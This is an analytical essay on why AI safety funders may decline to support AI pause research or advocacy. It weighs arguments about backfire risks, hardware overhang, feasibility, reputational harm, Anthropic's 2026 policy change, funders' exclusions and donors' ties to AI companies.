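Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that *d* is negative. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they test it, fix the faults and test again. A pause would interrupt this cycle by limiting alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which in her view was already about as well aligned as it could be.

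Belrose supports this with the field's history. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and mostly did theory. She thinks this work achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading mistaken ideas about how AI would behave. She expects a pause would bring back the same conditions. She also doubts that anyone can stop capability research while keeping alignment research going, because the same methods often advance both. For instance, training models on human ratings of their answers made them both better behaved and more useful.

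Michael Dickens, who explained his support for pause advocacy in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, disagrees. He is 90% confident that companies could learn nearly as much about alignment from models three-quarters as good as the best ones, and 60% confident that the newest models teach researchers as much about capabilities as about alignment. He thinks a company should stop, learn what it can from its current model and publish a report on how a stronger one would help. It should resume only if outside alignment researchers strongly agree that the report is reasonable.

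Belrose's example is more dated than her principle. Anthropic (2026) describes the language models of September 2023 as essentially chat interfaces, whereas today's can browse the web, run code and carry out many steps on their own. If a pause began now, researchers would have far more to study than GPT-4. But some faults may appear only in systems more capable than any that exist, and nobody could test a remedy for those during a pause. This drawback grows with the length of the pause, but it is a weak argument against pause research, which could work out what experiments a pause should still allow.

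### Whether progress would jump afterwards

Another objection is that AI might advance in one leap when a pause ends, rather than in many small steps. Most proposals restrict the training of AI models but not the development of better chips. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued, the same sum would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. Companies could then use all of that improvement at once. People in the field call the unused capacity a hardware overhang.

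Belrose thinks sudden leaps account for almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment. When progress is gradual, researchers can use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones. After a leap, the new system may be so far ahead of its predecessors that neither they nor humans can correct it. She accepts that lifting a pause slowly would reduce the danger, but she doubts that governments would manage it, particularly with countries outside the pause catching up.

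The size of the overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. At the rate Belrose uses, chips would improve by only about 15% during the six-month pause proposed in the FLI letter. The overhang would be larger if companies kept buying chips during the pause, but still far less than sixteenfold. Her objection is much stronger against a long pause that does not restrict chips. Karnofsky's ideal pause would have covered chip production, and the MIRI team's draft treaty limits how many chips anyone can keep outside monitored facilities.

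Dickens also points out that a pause would reduce demand for AI chips and so slow their improvement. He cites a report by the research group AI Impacts, which looked for overhangs in other industries and found none that behaved the way people fear with AI. The comparison with AI is loose, so this is only modest evidence.

Even if there were a jump, a pause might still be worthwhile. It would give alignment researchers more years in total but fewer years with nearly dangerous models before the dangerous ones arrive. Whether that is better depends on how much they can learn from weaker models, so this dispute depends on the previous one. The overhang is a reason for funders not to campaign for a careless pause. It is also a good research topic, because someone would have to decide whether to restrict chips and how quickly to lift the restrictions.

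### Whether development would move elsewhere

Belrose distinguishes the pause its supporters would design from the one governments would adopt. She expects the adopted pause to cover only some Western countries. Researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs with companies in other countries, perhaps remotely, and the governments of those countries would invest heavily to get ahead. Some laboratories in the pausing countries would secretly rent computing power abroad. Others would exploit the legal definition of a frontier model, for example by building a model that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. Safety researchers might have to wait for official approval of their experiments.

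A month later, Karnofsky similarly feared that campaigning for a pause would produce a "partial pause", in which cautious people stopped working on AI and reckless people raced ahead. He did not think all partial pauses were bad. He thought an American moratorium on the largest training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first, because it would show other countries how serious the danger was. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president would probably cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

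The break-even example shows how this weakens the case for advocacy. Suppose a well-designed pause cuts the risk by 10 points, a badly designed one raises it by 3, and 30% of the pauses a campaign might bring about would be well designed. The average pause then cuts the risk by only 0.9 points. With the same harm as before, a campaign grant must raise the chance of a pause by about 1.4 points to match the alignment grant, roughly eleven times the 0.125 points it needed when every pause was well designed. If fewer than about 23% of pauses would be well designed, campaigning raises the risk on average.

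The same numbers favour research. If there is a 5% chance that governments will try some kind of pause whatever the funder does, a research grant can match the alignment grant by raising the share of well-designed pauses from 30% to about 31.5%, without making a pause any more likely. The more someone fears a botched pause, the more they should value knowing how to avoid one, provided they think governments might attempt a pause. If that chance is 1% rather than 5%, the research has to raise the share by nearly 8 points, which would be a large effect for one grant.

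### Whether any coalition would be broad enough

Belrose thinks a pause that included every important country is very unlikely, because each government would gain economically and militarily by refusing to join, or by joining and cheating. She doesn't find the ban on chemical weapons encouraging, since advanced AI would be far more useful than chemical weapons. She expects countries to treat AI as they treated the atomic bomb, which the major powers raced to build.

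Dickens answers that treaties limited the nuclear arms race reasonably well, and that China trails the United States and seems less interested in racing, though he calls this last judgement amateurish. By *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he agreed that a pause was probably not feasible and said he didn't expect the plan to work. He still supported it as the "least-bad plan" because he thought everything else was even less likely to prevent a catastrophe. He and Belrose therefore disagree more about how well things will go without a treaty than about the odds of getting one.

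Doubt about feasibility is a weak argument against pause research, because it can change what is feasible. A government that can't tell whether its rivals are cheating has good reason to refuse a treaty, and better inspection methods would remove that reason. A negative result would also be valuable, because if researchers showed that nobody could detect secret training runs, donors could stop paying for campaigns that depended on detecting them. A funder can reject the research over feasibility only if it is confident that no government will ever want a pause, however practical one becomes.

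Belrose has another objection, which does count against research that would make a pause easier to enforce. After some readers misunderstood her, she added a note saying that she would oppose a global pause even if it were achievable. She argues that enforcing one would probably require some form of global government, which could become a permanent tyranny. She put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30% to 40% if a global pause worked.

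But the estimate is a ballpark figure, and it depends on whether enforcement means something like a treaty with inspectors or a world authority with its own army. Dickens notes that many industries face much stricter rules than AI without this leading to totalitarianism. He thinks controls on AI chips as strict as those on pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people can turn into methamphetamine, would be enough to slow and monitor the development of AI hardware. Belrose allowed that an ordinary treaty might be enough, but thought it more likely that a pause would need something stronger. Pause researchers could help to establish how much enforcement a pause would need, though someone who takes her figure seriously may think even that work too risky.

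### Karnofsky's alternative

In October 2023, Karnofsky wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. He wanted a global, legally enforced halt to making general-purpose AI more capable, including through better algorithms and more chips for large training runs. The halt would end when people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resume before the next dangerous step. He thought the right total length of these pauses might be decades.

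Karnofsky was nevertheless unsure whether to campaign for it, or for any other particular policy. Some people considered the dangers remote or far-fetched. Others expected safety research to keep up, or worried more about rival countries. He thought they were unlikely to unite behind an immediate halt but might all accept a conditional one. Under a responsible scaling policy, a company names dangerous capabilities in advance, tests its models for them, and stops if a model has them before the right safeguards are in place. He hoped laws would follow, since he didn't think voluntary policies alone could contain the risks.

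This gave funders who took AI risk seriously a coherent reason to decline pause advocacy. They could pay for tests of dangerous capabilities instead, and expect the results to trigger a pause when one was needed, with more allies than a protest movement could attract. It was a weaker reason to decline pause research, because a conditional pause still needs rules about when to stop, how to check that everyone has stopped, and when to resume. But Karnofsky also said in a footnote that somebody should be trying advocacy, because people would learn a great deal about whether the public would support a pause.

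### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage from the policy stating that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that has no such requirement.

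Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The policy also requires a risk report on the company's models every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as targets rather than firm commitments.

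Anthropic acknowledged in an accompanying announcement that part of its original plan had failed. It had expected that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests gave ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the company expected that it couldn't achieve some of the later safeguards alone.

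Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the new policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he pushed for the change for about a year and thinks it will reduce risk (Karnofsky, 2026). The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would reach capabilities that called for protection against government-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without a pause, possibly of years, or an equally large slowdown. Keeping the old pledge might therefore soon have required one or the other. He opposes one company stopping alone without clear evidence of danger, because he thinks other people would see it as a false alarm. But he can imagine a future in which a company should stop to warn others.

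He also denies that this reverses his earlier position. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of responsible scaling, and the original proposal by the research organisation METR allowed a company to continue if its rivals refused to stop. In a comment under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that in 2023 he wrote about consensus leading to regulation, not about companies stopping by themselves. The record mostly supports him. Still, he acknowledges that people could easily think Anthropic had promised to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A funder could reasonably have relied on the promise.

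GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* highlights that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could force it to take very costly measures or pause. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a question of trust and lists the abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

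This weakens the 2023 argument for relying on responsible scaling to bring about a pause. The company most associated with the idea no longer promises to stop when its safeguards fall short. The ambiguous test results are a deeper problem, because they would also affect a version of the policy written into law. Regulators who waited for clear proof of danger might act too late.

The change strengthens the case for research more clearly than the case for pause advocacy. If biological tests that worried Anthropic's own staff failed to move governments, a campaign group may struggle too. But Anthropic now says that adequate safety depends on what all the leading developers do, and it will match its industry-wide recommendations only if it can be confident about its competitors. Verification researchers are trying to provide that confidence. Anthropic had issued four further versions of the policy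 by 8 July 2026, so the details may keep changing. Still, any funder that declined pause work in 2023 because it trusted conditional pauses had a clear reason to reconsider in 2026.

### The case that policy work is neglected

Unlike funders who prefer alignment research, Dickens favours policy work, because he doubts that alignment research will succeed in time and thinks it already receives much more money. He suggests that donating to prevent a catastrophe is like voting, in that a donation matters only if it changes the outcome. If solving alignment would cost far more than donors will ever spend, an extra grant is unlikely to do so.

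Dickens's median guesses in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* were that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion on it. Alignment grants could still do good, because both guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. For example, if the median ratio of cost to spending is 100, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, there is about a 9% chance that the spending is enough. Dickens therefore built a model with wide ranges for both amounts. In it, a donation to policy was about three times as effective as one to technical research. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, it was more than 1,000 times as effective. Technical research was the more effective option if there was close to an even chance of solving alignment without government intervention.

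The model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for the answer itself. Dickens calls the numbers made up and says he built the model after deciding to donate to policy. If the result had disagreed with him, he would have tried changing the model before changing his mind. The estimate of $1 billion also looks low now that the main AI safety funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026 alone, although only part of that will go to alignment research. The choice still depends on how likely alignment is to be solved without government help. Under Dickens's model, a funder should prefer technical research if they put that chance at about 50%, but not if they think it is very low.

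Dickens made a broader attempt in September 2025, in a review of the field for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He argued that AI regulation was at least popular with the public, and that SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, had passed the legislature before the governor vetoed it. By contrast, he thought researchers knew enough about alignment to say that they were nowhere near solving it. But a bill that requires safety precautions is much easier to pass than a halt to frontier AI, so SB 1047's near success is weak evidence about the chance of a pause.

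The review named four top ideas, in no particular order:

- talking to policymakers about the risk of extinction from AI
- drafting legislation to reduce that risk
- persuading AI companies to train models that treat animals better
- planning how to protect animals after AI transforms the world

None of the four is specifically about a pause, even though Dickens thinks a moratorium on frontier AI would be the best outcome. He listed peaceful protests and direct lobbying for an international treaty as honourable mentions. His rough calculation suggested that talking to policymakers was more cost-effective than protesting. He said the treaty might have made the top group if he had known how to bring one about.

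Dickens narrowed his review to AI risk advocacy and animal welfare before he compared individual projects, so it doesn't rank everything a donor could fund. He doubted that he would have recommended any alignment research even if he had looked into it, but he never compared it with pause work in detail, so the review doesn't show that pause work is better. He also spent only three months on the review, had no background in policy and made no serious attempt to measure how much money each field received.

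Someone who wants a pause can still rank other projects higher. A donor who accepted all of Dickens's premises might fund lobbyists and legal drafters and give little to a group with "pause" in its name. Dickens also prefers advocacy to research, because policy research already has more money and staff, and because research takes a long time to produce results when there may be little time left. He makes an exception for practical research on a halt, and asks for more study of what it would take to enforce one and which warning signs should trigger it.

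## Fear of political and reputational damage

A funder may see merit in a pause group's work but decline to fund it because the funder's other grantees depend on the goodwill of officials and AI companies. Some of those grantees brief legislators or comment on draft rules. If officials decide that everyone in AI safety wants to shut the industry down, they may stop listening to these grantees too, and the funder would lose far more than the amount of the grant.

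### Why a small grant can carry a large risk

The break-even example used an expected harm of 0.0025 percentage points for a pause grant. Losing access to officials could cause about that much harm. Suppose a funder's policy grantees together cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and can do so only with that access. If one pause grant has a 0.25% chance of ending it, the expected harm is 0.25% of 1 point, or 0.0025 points.

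This harm depends on what else the funder supports and hardly at all on the size of the grant. A $50,000 protest could put as much at risk as a $5 million campaign. The largest funders therefore have the most reason to be cautious, because they have the most grantees to protect.

The risk to a funder also depends on what officials would object to. They might object only if they learn that the same foundation funds both the think tank advising them and the protest outside. In that case another donor could safely fund the protest, and a sensible adviser would refer the group to one. But if the protest makes everyone who warns about AI look foolish, the damage is the same whoever pays, and a cautious funder would prefer the protest to go unfunded.

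Neither version of this fear gives donors much reason to refuse to fund research that involves no public campaigning. A study of how to inspect data centres puts no pressure on officials, and some of them might want to read it. The fear could still affect researchers at organisations that also campaign, such as MIRI, because unrestricted donations fund both the research and the campaigning.

### What people said about PauseAI

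A computer science student asked on an online forum why people who want AI to slow down don't all publicly support PauseAI. The student thought anyone with a different plan should be able to show it was better than pausing.

Several answers were about losing influence. One person wrote that AI safety has very little political capital, and that asking for a pause lets listeners easily ignore everything else you say. He preferred to persuade companies to adopt safeguards that would use less of that capital. Someone else wanted to influence regulation now and feared that demanding a pause would get people "thrown out of the room". That person was still glad that a few campaigners were keeping the idea alive in case of a disaster. Another person said that once officials have refused a pause, it may be hard to ask them for anything else.

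Others had reasons unrelated to access. One said that PauseAI wants the more responsible companies to pause even if their rivals don't, which many people in AI safety oppose. He also doubted that a more popular version of the group could exist, since any organisation with definite demands will put off some people who like the general idea. A supporter of PauseAI US admitted to feeling silly about it, because protests seem low-status compared with machine learning research or long policy reports. Pause research mostly consists of such reports, so this embarrassment wouldn't hold it back.

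These answers show that some people who care about AI risk do fear losing access. They are weak evidence about funders, because the respondents were self-selected and none claimed to speak for a funder. No one described an official who had cancelled a meeting or ignored a report because of a pause campaign.

### Progress out of public view

Luke Muehlhauser worked on AI governance and policy grants at Open Philanthropy, so his views are closer to the funding decisions. Writing for himself, he credited most of the concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of public view. His examples of progress included the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' responsible scaling policies, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He thought that unclear evidence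 and the small number of deaths caused by AI limited what public argument could achieve.

Muehlhauser called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and wanted people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to argue their case "loudly and repeatedly". He considered public argument possibly necessary but far from sufficient. His remarks support a preference for insiders' work, but he did not recommend keeping noisy campaigners at a distance, and his remarks do not show that he feared a pause campaign would reduce insiders' access.

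His list of successes is also a slightly unfair comparison. Donors had spent very little on public campaigns about AI, so there were few that could have succeeded. He acknowledged that earlier public writing about AI risk had influenced many of the insiders. One of his examples looks weaker since February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

Dickens accepts that a popular movement might go in a direction its founders did not want. But he thinks this has already happened with closed-door lobbying, so he doubts that a movement could do worse.

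### Objections to the campaign groups

A funder can support a pause and still object to the people campaigning for one. In 2024 the head of another small AI safety charity, who was raising money himself, argued that PauseAI probably did more harm than good and that PauseAI US was worse. PauseAI's website had at some point implied that malicious users would more likely than not use AI to hack everything, shut down the internet and make society collapse. He warned that anyone who knew about cybersecurity and read this would dismiss the rest of PauseAI's case. PauseAI's leaders corrected the text after he spoke to them, but he doubted that they had a way to catch future mistakes.

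He criticized PauseAI US for a February 2024 protest against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". OpenAI was working on open-source cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. The slogan was literally true, but he said some protesters felt deceived when they learned the details.

Dickens read the critic's exchange with the head of PauseAI US and considered the episode less serious than the critic did. He kept the group among his top candidates for a donation. He wrote that a better protest group would not have made the mistake, but that most possible protest groups would be worse. Another defender argued that there was too little time to wait for campaigners who got everything right. The critic replied that he was asking for honesty, not inaction, and that manipulation would backfire.

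One reader of PauseAI's appeal for money in 2026 complained that donors could not judge PauseAI without knowing its history with PauseAI US, which the appeal mentioned only as a separate organisation with different leaders. A PauseAI staff member first replied that the group wanted to be thoughtful about how it described other organisations, and the reader felt that she was managing him rather than answering. She then explained that people already confused the two groups and that a longer account would have made this worse. She asked for a few days to prepare an accurate answer. He thanked her but doubted that it would be substantive.

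Some alignment researchers may also dislike PauseAI's attitude to their work. One critic objected to the group's position, which he understood as cautious support for some technical safety research. He argued that without an international agreement, companies will build advanced AI anyway, and successful alignment research will then matter most. A PauseAI sympathiser, who did not speak for the group, replied that some so-called safety research mainly makes models more capable, and that some leaves researchers dependent on AI companies. A funder with many alignment grantees could find this dispute awkward even if no officials knew about it.

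A group's reputation may also suffer because of what another group does, since an official who has never heard of either may confuse them. Stop AI, a separate organisation, has blocked traffic and the entrances to OpenAI's offices. Dickens would not fund it, and found blocking traffic much harder to defend than blocking a company's doors. A supporter said that Stop AI had accepted this criticism and now blocked only OpenAI's gates, hoping to argue in court that it broke the law to prevent a greater harm.

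These concerns could justify refusing to fund a particular campaign group, or paying for better fact-checking and training, but they don't justify refusing to fund a treaty study by someone else.

### PauseAI's case for a movement

In its 2026 appeal, PauseAI responds to the argument about access by arguing that access to politicians is of little use without public pressure. It gives the hypothetical example of a policy expert who convinces a member of the European Parliament that advanced AI is dangerous. The member still does nothing, because acting would use up political capital and her voters never mention the subject. If they had been writing to her for six months, she could have acted on the same briefing. PauseAI reports that one member, Saskia Bricmont, told it at a conference in February that she agreed with the group but needed more public support.

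On this account, campaigners make the insiders' access more useful. PauseAI thinks an international pause has five requirements:

- a public mandate that makes signing politically rewarding
- enough agreement among elites that a pause is the responsible choice
- political will in several major powers
- a technical and legal plan that is ready to use
- the ability to turn a sudden crisis into political action

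PauseAI works on building a public mandate, political will and readiness for a crisis, and leaves most of the other work to experts and policy organisations. So it needs pause researchers too, because if it persuaded governments to act, they would still need a treaty to sign.

PauseAI acknowledges that a mass movement could drift, polarise people or turn against AI in general, and says it has designed its structure and strategy to prevent this. It also says it would support a better way of preventing catastrophe than a pause if one emerged. Donors may wonder how easily its leaders could persuade thousands of volunteers to campaign for something else.

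Bricmont's remark is only an anecdote, and asking for more public support can be a polite way to promise nothing. Still, she is a named politician who said the obstacle was a lack of public pressure, and the people who feared losing access offered no comparable example. Neither side has much evidence about how officials react to pause campaigns. Interviewing a few dozen legislative staff would be a cheap way to get some.

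### The areas Good Ventures left

Advisers such as Open Philanthropy can only direct money that donors are willing to give. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would not enter new ones in the near term. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that Good Ventures would not fund, for example, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. The announcement did not list every area, but one person familiar with the animal welfare grants said the excluded areas also included wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing.

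Moskovitz told critics of the decision that "PR risk" was too narrow a description of his reasons. He also had limited energy, attention and political influence, and considered these scarcer than money. Work on digital minds, for instance, might lead people to think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious. He wanted other donors to fund such work and help defend it.

Giving through an intermediary would not have solved Moskovitz's problem. He had once suggested endowing an independent organisation to make the more unusual grants, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. He had already had a similar experience in San Francisco, where he and Tuna supported a group in 2019 that later backed Chesa Boudin, the city's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not even voted for Boudin, but many people there blamed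 him anyway.

This is good evidence that concern about reputation changed what Good Ventures, the field's largest donor, would fund, but there is no evidence that it excluded pause work. Nobody named pause research or pause advocacy among the excluded areas, and Moskovitz said he wanted to give AI safety more of his attention. Someone in the discussion said that some of the excluded areas were "on the AI side", but this could have meant digital minds.

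Dickens had suspected Open Philanthropy of avoiding AI policy groups that openly prioritized extinction risk or worked against AI companies. When asked about this, he said that as far as he could tell, Open Philanthropy had not explicitly blacklisted any strategy. One of its grantmakers also told him that it had recently recommended a grant to Palisade Research, one of his top five choices.

Pause work could still have lost out indirectly. If staff thought of it as a new area, the default against new areas would have kept it out without anyone deciding against a pause. Pause researchers might also have been passed over because of their associations. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, complained that the new policy resembled a blacklist of the whole rationalist community, which gathers around LessWrong and includes many of MIRI's supporters. Moskovitz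 replied that he had needed to generalize because he could not get to know everyone in that community, and that he had disagreed with too many past results to trust it by default.

Any such obstacle has since shrunk. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider funding work on digital minds, and in 2026 Moskovitz gave $10 million to MIRI, whose proposed treaty would halt frontier AI development for decades. He is unlikely to have made that gift if he found the idea of a pause too embarrassing to support.

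### Habryka and Muehlhauser on the donor's influence

After the American elections of November 2024, Muehlhauser tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's AI grants. Readers asked whether Good Ventures refused to fund conservative groups. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but said his team regularly recommended such groups to other donors. Millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available. His team had searched for years and found only a few groups it thought good enough.

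Habryka replied that this understated the influence of Good Ventures, which he expected to remain the source of at least 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. Staff had to stay on good terms with their main donor, and repeated disagreements would strain the relationship. He therefore expected them to misjudge how much good a grant would do when the donor had strong views related to reputation. They would also consider whether anyone was likely to fund a proposal before investigating it.

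This could happen without a formal ban. Suppose Good Ventures accepts almost everything the staff recommend, but other donors accept only 40%. Staff must then investigate an average of two and a half proposals to get one grant from an outside donor. If investigations take equally long, staff with limited time will do more good by working on proposals Good Ventures likes, unless the other proposals are at least two and a half times as valuable. After a few years, applicants may stop submitting proposals that Good Ventures is unlikely to fund.

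Muehlhauser said the 95% figure was wrong, particularly for his own team. Habryka had also claimed that when Open Philanthropy declined to recommend a grant in the past, outsiders could roughly assume most staff didn't think it was more cost-effective than the grants it did recommend. Muehlhauser doubted this had ever been true. He said staff often disagreed about grants and had never decided by majority vote. Habryka answered that until late 2023, Open Philanthropy staff had told him it would be extraordinary to reject a grant that most of them thought was much better than average.

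The argument about the figure was partly about how to count money from other donors. Muehlhauser pointed to a large pooled fund to which other donors had contributed most of the money. Habryka gave Open Philanthropy half the credit for raising it, which he valued at about $10 million a year. Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, so outside money would reach roughly 5% only if there were three such funds. Habryka offered to bet that Good Ventures' true share in 2024 was above 90%, but he conceded that it might be substantially lower in AI governance and policy, the area that matters for pause work.

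Habryka had reasons to be critical, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding most of his organisation's projects apart from LessWrong. Muehlhauser was defending his own team. Neither gave an example of a pause proposal that staff had liked but withheld because of Moskovitz's reputation. Their exchange makes such a case plausible, and the applicant would probably never have known. Such a case would also be hard to classify, because the donor's preference may be deliberate, while the staff's habit of anticipating it is closer to inertia.

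### The dispute over SFF's 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a more recent example of a funder rejecting work that its own evaluators liked. Its *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's grant process, takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to make. SFC can refuse to facilitate a grant, and is most likely to do so when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit.

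In 2026 SFC asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose effects were in dispute. Nine organisations took part, and four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Panel members could give a positive or negative opinion on a proposal, or abstain. SFC usually told the evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its staff and the donors could see which organisation had given which opinion.

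SFC first told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants. It now says this was a miscommunication and that the panel's opinions were never binding. In September its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators", according to Manifund. Lack of money does not seem to explain the refusal of grants, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds, and the main round alone recommended $63 million.

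On a panel like this, one organisation's fear of losing access could lead to the rejection of another's grant. Established groups have relationships with officials and companies to protect, and SFC deliberately chose some that worked in the same areas as the applicants. These groups may know best which campaigns would backfire, but they may also be too cautious about newcomers, and an applicant cannot easily answer an objection from an anonymous organisation.

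According to Manifund, SFC also doesn't want to deal with anyone who promotes violence, or to support projects that are likely to make public debate about AI angrier and cruder. In October SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements that it found objectionable and disturbing. He had already received a Speculation Grant. SFF will therefore act on what a grantee says in public, but this case isn't evidence that it objects to a pause.

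It is not known whether SFC turned down any pause groups. Neither SFC's account of the panel nor Manifund's description of the dispute names a blocked applicant. An angry protest campaign would be an obvious candidate for rejection under the standard on public discussion, but so would many other kinds of political work.

SFF is not against restricting AI. Manifund lists speed limits, veto committees and off-switches among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original donor. A group with a calm proposal for an off-switch would fit his priorities and easily meet SFC's standard. The policy therefore gives SFF a reason to reject some advocates while funding researchers who want much the same outcome.

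If AI causes more chaos in the coming years, SFC expects more AI grants to carry serious risks and expects to refuse more of them. PauseAI is preparing for a crisis in which governments suddenly become willing to act. SFC could therefore become more cautious just when pause campaigners most want to expand.

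## Donors' ties to AI companies

Some critics suspect the large funders have a conflict of interest. Several people who fund AI safety work have invested in AI companies, some of their advisers have relatives or friends at these companies, and many organisations hope for donations from company staff. A pause would cost the companies a lot of money. A funder with ties to them might therefore turn down work on a pause for reasons that have little to do with its merits, perhaps without realising it.

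### What each tie would predict

A donor who owns shares loses money if a pause lowers their value. If *V* is the value of the shares, *f* the fraction of it that a pause would wipe out, and *q* the amount by which a grant raises the chance of a pause, then the grant's expected cost to the donor, beyond the grant itself, is

*V* × *f* × *q*

Suppose a $1 million grant raises the chance of a pause by 0.1 percentage points, as in the break-even example, and a pause would halve the share price. The expected loss on the shares is $500,000 for a donor who holds $1 billion of them and $5,000 for one who holds $10 million. If this theory is right, donors would avoid pause work in proportion to their holdings and stop avoiding it once they had sold or given away the shares. They would also be as wary of funding research as of funding protest if both made a pause equally likely.

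Friendship and family ties would influence grants differently from shareholdings. A grantmaker whose friends work at Anthropic might trust the company's safety plans too readily and dislike funding a protest outside its offices. Someone who hopes to work there has a similar reason to stay on good terms with the company. Both could still criticise OpenAI harshly, and they would have little objection to funding a technical report on inspecting data centres. Their reluctance would continue even if the donor they advised sold every share.

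The hope of future gifts from AI companies' staff probably matters most to advisers and charities that are looking for new donors. That hope has probably grown as the staff have become richer and found it easier to sell shares. Applicants might respond to it too, for instance by leaving the word "pause" out of a proposal.

### Anthropic's first investors

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, $124 million in May 2021, according to the company's announcement. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which Manifund says is now called Macroscopic.

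These investors, or organisations they fund, provide most AI safety philanthropy. Coefficient, SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences gave about $484 million of the $566 million that the main funders gave in 2025, or 86%. But this doesn't show how much any of the investors would now lose from a pause, because someone who invested in 2021 may since have sold shares or given them to charity. The overlap also makes the theory harder to test, because there are few large funders without a link to Anthropic to compare them with.

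The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's board, has a much larger and more obvious financial interest. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the foundation owns 26% of the company and values the stake at about $130 billion. That implies an out-of-date valuation of $500 billion for OpenAI. At the $1.25 trillion that OpenAI was seeking by December 2026, the stake would be worth $325 billion. Under the same assumptions as before, a $1 million grant for pause work would then cost the foundation about $160 million in expectation.

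The OpenAI Foundation's AI programme covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. It does not include work on a pause, which fits the theory that owning shares in AI companies makes donors reluctant to fund such work. But the foundation has not published a list of its AI grants, and it needs campaign groups less than other donors do because it could try to slow OpenAI through the board it appoints.

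### Family, friends and future jobs

Holden Karnofsky had the closest personal ties. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025), while also leading Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, and disclosed in its published explanation that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI. The siblings later co-founded Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in January 2025.

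Disclosures like this one, and the one in his essay on pausing, let readers discount someone's judgement, but they don't remove that person from a decision. A recusal rule would, and a record of who recused themselves from which grants would be better evidence than the disclosures.

The advisers' ties matter because the donors depend on the advisers. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Moskovitz and Tuna therefore work closely with Coefficient's staff.

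Anthropic also has wider social ties to effective altruism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Dario Amodei and his colleagues Amanda Askell and Jack Clark have publicly promised to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. A young grantmaker at such a conference could easily meet friends, future employers and future donors.

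The effect of these ties is hard to separate from the effect of shared beliefs. People who worried about AI early and thought careful companies could help were likely to join Anthropic or to work for a funder that thought the same. The two groups might reject pause campaigns for the same reasons even if they had never met.

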